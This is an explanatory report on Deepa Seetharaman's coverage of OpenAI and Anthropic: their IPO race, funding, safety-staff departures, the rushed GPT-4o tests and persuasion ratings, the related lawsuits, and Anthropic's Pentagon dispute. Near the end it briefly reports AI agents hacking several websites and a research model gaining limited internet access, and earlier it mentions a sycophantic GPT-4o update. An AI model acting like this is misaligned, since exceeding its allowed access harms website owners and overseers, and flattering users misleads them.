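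In January 2025, news came out that OpenAI was seeking about $40 billion at a valuation of up to $340 billion. CNBC confirmed this in a story carried by NBC New York, which said SoftBank would contribute $15 billion to $25 billion. OpenAI got the $40 billion, but at a valuation of $300 billion (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value*). The words "up to" matter because figures reported during negotiations are often the most the company hopes for.

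Seetharaman, Echo Wang, Kenrick Cai and Krystal Hu reported for Reuters that OpenAI was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the general public. *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cited three people familiar with the plans, who said OpenAI was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026 and raising at least $60 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027.

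OpenAI expected its sales to reach an annual rate of about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so a $1 trillion valuation would be 50 times that. Its losses were growing too. Investors would pay that price only if they expected years of extraordinary growth.

A spokesperson told Reuters that an IPO was "not our focus" and that OpenAI couldn't possibly have set a date. Altman said on a podcast that there was no specific plan, according to Fortune (2025). But that same week he had called an IPO "the most likely path for us", because of how much money OpenAI would need. The story's sources had said the plans were early and could change, so the replies contradict it less than they seem to. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO about seven months later.

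### The race to go public

Anthropic filed for an IPO first, on 1 June 2026. Its filing was also confidential, which let it start the process without showing its accounts to competitors. Manya Saini, Deborah Sophia and Wang wrote the Reuters report, which ThePrint published as *AI giant Anthropic files for IPO, edges ahead of rival OpenAI* (2026). Seetharaman is one of three people credited with additional reporting. According to the report, Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February, which put it ahead of OpenAI.

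OpenAI filed a week later. Seetharaman and Wang then described the race in *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, which Inside Retail republished. OpenAI had told some investors it was aiming for September. According to three people, Friar and Altman clashed over whether the company could be ready so soon, and Altman told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said Friar had since told advisers that the leadership agreed on timing. Some banks were working for both companies and set up barriers between their teams, because executives at each company kept asking about the other's plans.

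Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, argued that the companies had a practical reason to hurry, because the first to list could set the pattern for how AI companies report their finances. Going first would help Anthropic in its dispute with OpenAI over revenue, in which Anthropic argues that it is the "principal" in each sale and the cloud companies are only distributors. Luria also thought the listings might use up the money available on Wall Street. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook saw an advantage in going second, since OpenAI could watch how investors reacted to Anthropic's audited accounts before setting its own price.

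OpenAI soon slowed its plans to go public. In late June the New York Times reported that it was leaning toward 2027. According to The Decoder's summary, the reasons were volatile markets, SpaceX's weak shares after its own IPO, OpenAI's heavy losses and stalled growth in ChatGPT users. On 11 September, Altman ruled out 2026 for a different reason. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", as Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). AI agents had recently hacked several websites, and OpenAI was discussing whether to pause some of its work.

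Safety may have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI was already leaning toward a delay for financial reasons more than two months earlier. Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously good for its shareholders, and a pause is probably easier to explain to a few private investors than to the stock market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development the day after Altman's interview, but his company still went ahead with its IPO.

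In October, OpenAI tried to raise money privately before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors. It first sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when AI stocks fell and some investors cut their commitments, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI still plans to list in 2027.

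Anthropic began trading on 19 November. It had priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The company itself sold about 956 million shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, about four times what OpenAI had been seeking a few weeks earlier. The shares closed their first day up 17% at $97.17, according to AP's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026). Luria's warning about limited capital looks fairly accurate in hindsight, though the October fall in AI stocks would have hurt OpenAI's fundraising anyway.

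### Researchers

Seetharaman herself reported little on recruiting by Meta, xAI and Google. Her colleagues wrote many of the Journal's well-known stories about Meta's 2025 hiring campaign, and her main stories on the AI race don't document particular pay offers. Those stories give more detail about the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic and the bad feeling that followed.

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left with several others in late 2020. Many OpenAI employees saw the departures as a rebuke to Altman, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI*. When the board fired Altman three years later, directors briefly spoke to Amodei about merging the two companies under his leadership. Three people said the idea infuriated many OpenAI employees, who stayed angry after Altman returned. By 2026, Anthropic's rapid growth was demoralizing some of OpenAI's staff, and two people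 said Denise Dresser's internal messages were partly meant to reassure employees.

The labs also compete by changing what their existing researchers work on. Three people told Seetharaman and Wang that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into Codex.

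Sometimes a company takes on a whole team at once without buying the startup they work for. Microsoft did this when it hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Nvidia got the people it wanted from Groq through a similar deal.

Share sales help labs keep their employees. Employees of a private company may own valuable shares they cannot sell, which makes a rival's cash offer more tempting. Fortune (2025) reported that a share sale OpenAI planned for that August was open only to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, which gave new researchers a good reason to stay that long. Anthropic may find it easier to recruit for now because its shares trade on a stock exchange, while OpenAI's staff must wait for the company to arrange a sale or go public.

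## What did she report about commercial pressure and safety?

The Journal published Seetharaman's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* on 27 September 2024, two days after OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, resigned. More than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, and she linked the departures to OpenAI's change from a nonprofit lab into a company that sells products. Employees complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety tests, according to a summary of the story on Slashdot (2024).

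There is good evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests of one model, GPT-4o. The evidence that it therefore released something dangerous is much weaker.

### Who left, and why

Some of the best-known people to leave OpenAI had worked on safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led a team that studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. Both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". John Schulman, another co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. Fortune (2024) reported in October that, by the time Schulman left, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone within months.

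Seetharaman reported that OpenAI's leaders asked Sutskever to return soon after he left, and that he seriously considered it before they withdrew the offer. Her account complicates a later claim by Jay Edelson, a lawyer for a family suing OpenAI, that one of the company's top safety researchers quit over GPT-4o. Gizmodo identified the researcher as Sutskever, who left the day after the model's release. But he had voted to fire Altman the previous November and had not been back at work since, so GPT-4o can hardly be the whole explanation.

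OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called such comings and goings "pretty common". In May, Fortune (2024) had quoted an analyst who saw the normal problems of a very fast-growing company. Siegler replied that most startups don't lose nearly all their founders or go through a boardroom coup just as they become successful.

Twenty people were about 1% of OpenAI's staff, which had grown from under 800 to almost 1,800 in ten months. Losing half the safety researchers is much harder to call normal turnover, but commercial pressure may not have driven all of them out. Some may have left because of the fight over Altman's firing, and others because OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned in May, wrote that the nonprofit's control and the cap on profits were "part of why I joined". A Slashdot commenter similarly argued that the mission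 was part of researchers' compensation, so taking it away amounted to a pay cut.

### Nine days to test GPT-4o

In early 2023, OpenAI's staff reportedly urged Microsoft to slow down with Bing, and fifteen months later OpenAI's safety teams asked their bosses for more time.

Seetharaman reported that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, before staff had compiled all the safety-test data. The launch was on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post had already covered the hurried tests that July, citing three people.

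Four days after Seetharaman's story, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) published the most detailed public account, *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. They reported that the teams had nine days for their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date couldn't move. The tests were not completely finished or verified at launch, though the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to release.

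Kahn and colleagues wrote that they had independently confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with several sources. That makes the account more credible, although some of the same people may have talked to both publications.

OpenAI denied that it "cut corners" but admitted that the launch was stressful, according to The Decoder. An unnamed member of the team responsible for the tests said that staff completed all of them, but on a compressed schedule that was "just not the best way to do it". This person was partly defending OpenAI, which makes the admission about the schedule more credible.

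OpenAI tested GPT-4o for longer than the nine days. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes tests throughout training and "a final sweep before model launch". More than 100 outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming, from early March to late June. They continued for six weeks after the May launch, partly because that release produced only text and OpenAI was still preparing the voice features. The nine days were probably the last stretch of testing before launch, but they were also when staff had to decide whether the nearly finished model was safe.

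### The persuasion result

The most serious claim in Seetharaman's story came from people familiar with the project. They told her that an analysis done after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to do something. This test result did not show that the model had manipulated actual users.

At the time, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including persuasion. It had promised not to release a model rated high until safeguards brought the risk down to medium. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher believed GPT-4o "might" deserve a high rating. That is more tentative than the Journal's report that the model had exceeded the standard.

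OpenAI replied that the correct rating was medium and that a methodological flaw had produced the higher ones. It therefore agreed that later tests had given worse results and disputed only their soundness. It also pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. This is a weak answer because people may never know that a chatbot persuaded them.

OpenAI's system card, published in August, explains how the company reached its rating. Researchers compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the medium range. The voice version scored low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human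 conversations.

These results make a high rating surprising, since the text model had barely reached medium. One of the tests may well have been wrong, but outsiders can't tell which because OpenAI didn't describe the later tests in the card's section on persuasion.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models for persuasion before release (Axios, *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*, 2025). Oren Etzioni told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to measure before release and a company can ban manipulative uses in its terms of service. If persuasion is that hard to measure, OpenAI's explanation of the 2024 result is somewhat more believable, but it is also somewhat more likely that its original medium rating was wrong.

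### What the lawsuits take from the story

Several lawsuits over GPT-4o rely on the account of hurried tests. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also allege that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, Tech Policy Press reported. In the anonymous accounts given to Fortune, it was Murati who told the safety teams that the date couldn't change, though she may have been passing on Altman's decision.

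Two complaints from June 2026, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), make much the same allegation, that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a single week. Both quote an employee who said colleagues "planned the launch after-party" before knowing whether the model was safe. The quote comes from the Washington Post's report, so the complaints cover the same events as Seetharaman's story but may not rely on her work.

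Proving that the tests were rushed wouldn't prove that the rush caused these deaths or injuries. OpenAI's four risk areas were cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. None covered whether a lonely teenager might come to depend on a chatbot, so another month of the same tests might still have missed the problem. OpenAI knew of the possibility, because it wrote in the system card that some early testers had talked as if they had a bond with the model, and that the subject needed more study.

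Some of the Raines' allegations have little to do with haste. Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation. If true, this was a deliberate product decision that OpenAI could have made on any schedule.

A later episode shows more directly how a missing test can matter. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI admitted it had no specific tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, before it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Adam Raine died before that update came out, so it can't have played a part in his case.

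### Do investors cause the hurry?

Seetharaman said on the Journal's podcast in October 2024 that OpenAI needs investors because advanced models cost so much, and that investors want growth and predictability. She also said that OpenAI's choices become norms for its rivals because the company is so prominent.

OpenAI needed the money that autumn, when it was losing billions of dollars and trying to raise up to $7 billion. But Google, which could pay for its models out of its profits, was racing too, so competition might have produced much of the same haste even if OpenAI had never needed an outside investor.

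The best evidence that investors mattered concerns o1, a model for multi-step reasoning that OpenAI released in September 2024. One source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman wanted it out quickly, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead, and that he overruled teams who thought it wasn't ready. Staff were still refining the model weeks after its release, which they would normally have done beforehand. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, of the OpenAI board's safety committee, said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". The GPT-4o deadline is weaker evidence of investors' influence, since OpenAI chose it mainly because of Google.

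The Raines have made a similar argument in court. Their amended complaint includes as defendants up to ten investors, not yet identified, and alleges that they pressed OpenAI to release GPT-4o sooner, knowing that this would cut safety tests short.

Investors who want predictability could also discourage haste, since they usually dislike chaotic launches and the loss of three senior leaders in one day. Altman might have had a personal reason to want a more conventional company, because reports at the time said he could receive a large stake in it, though he denied there was any such plan.

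Some OpenAI employees objected that safety work hadn't shrunk, and that product work had grown around it. Even if they were right, safety staff could still have lost influence. If a company grows from 800 people to 1,800 and keeps 40 working on safety, their share of the staff falls from 5% to about 2%, and many more of their colleagues have a product to launch. But a small safety team has more influence than a large one if only the small team can stop a launch.

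I think the complaints that OpenAI was rushing and that it was losing its lead are consistent, though one critic thought they contradicted each other. A company that fears falling behind has more reason to rush. The complaints may also have come from different people, with safety staff worried about testing and other researchers worried about the quality of the technology.

AI companies influence each other's norms. OpenAI timed its launch around Google's conference to draw attention away from Google. In the safety rules it published in April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune.

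### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic also depended on investors and was preparing to go public when it refused terms that the US military wanted. In January 2026, Seetharaman, Jeans and Dastin reported in *Pentagon clashes with Anthropic over military AI use, sources say* that the two sides had reached a standstill under a contract worth up to $200 million, citing six people familiar with the matter. Three said the dispute was over safeguards that would prevent the government from using Anthropic's AI to target weapons autonomously or conduct surveillance inside the United States.

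Pentagon officials argued that they should be able to use commercial AI however they liked within US law, whatever the seller's policies. Anthropic's representatives worried that its models could help spy on Americans or choose targets without enough human oversight. In public, the company said only that it was having "productive discussions".

Some sources pointed out that the Pentagon couldn't simply ignore Anthropic's wishes, because the company had trained its models to avoid harmful actions and its staff would have to change the models.

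Jeans, Seetharaman and Mike Stone wrote in Reuters' *Anthropic digs in heels in dispute with Pentagon, source says* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Amodei an ultimatum at a meeting on 24 February. If Anthropic refused, the government might label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to change its rules. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic's technology as a danger and the second treats it as essential to the military.

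Several people described the ultimatum, and a senior Pentagon official gave the deadline as 5 p.m. that Friday. Only one person supported the headline claim that Anthropic had no intention of giving way. The same person said Amodei told Hegseth that the safeguards didn't interfere with current operations.

Other labs made different choices. xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its models at any level of secrecy, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. The Pentagon announced that week that it would use those models on classified networks, where Anthropic had until recently been the only supplier. OpenAI and Google were still negotiating over classified use. They had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified work, but that work was more likely to involve preparing presentations than developing weapons. The Pentagon was trying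 to set the norm for the whole industry, and one of the parties admitted to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs.

Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks, and Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

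The dispute shows that a lab under heavy commercial pressure can still refuse a customer. The contract was a small loss for a company that investors had just valued at $380 billion. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat because it could drive away other companies that do business with the government. Anthropic may also have expected its refusal to attract some customers and recruits, though there is no good evidence that this was why it refused.

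### Promises to pause

That same month, Anthropic dropped a different set of limits, its unilateral commitments to pause AI development if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. This fits Seetharaman's point about rivals' norms, although she did not uncover the change, which Anthropic announced itself. It also suggests that a lab may find it easier to refuse a particular use of its models than to stop building better ones.

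OpenAI, whose choices Seetharaman had criticized in 2024, paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 25 September, Satter, Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI was still trying to understand the extent of its agents' activity.

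OpenAI paused both times without waiting for its rivals to stop. But both pauses were short, and a lab can accept a two-week delay far more easily than an open-ended halt while its competitors continue.
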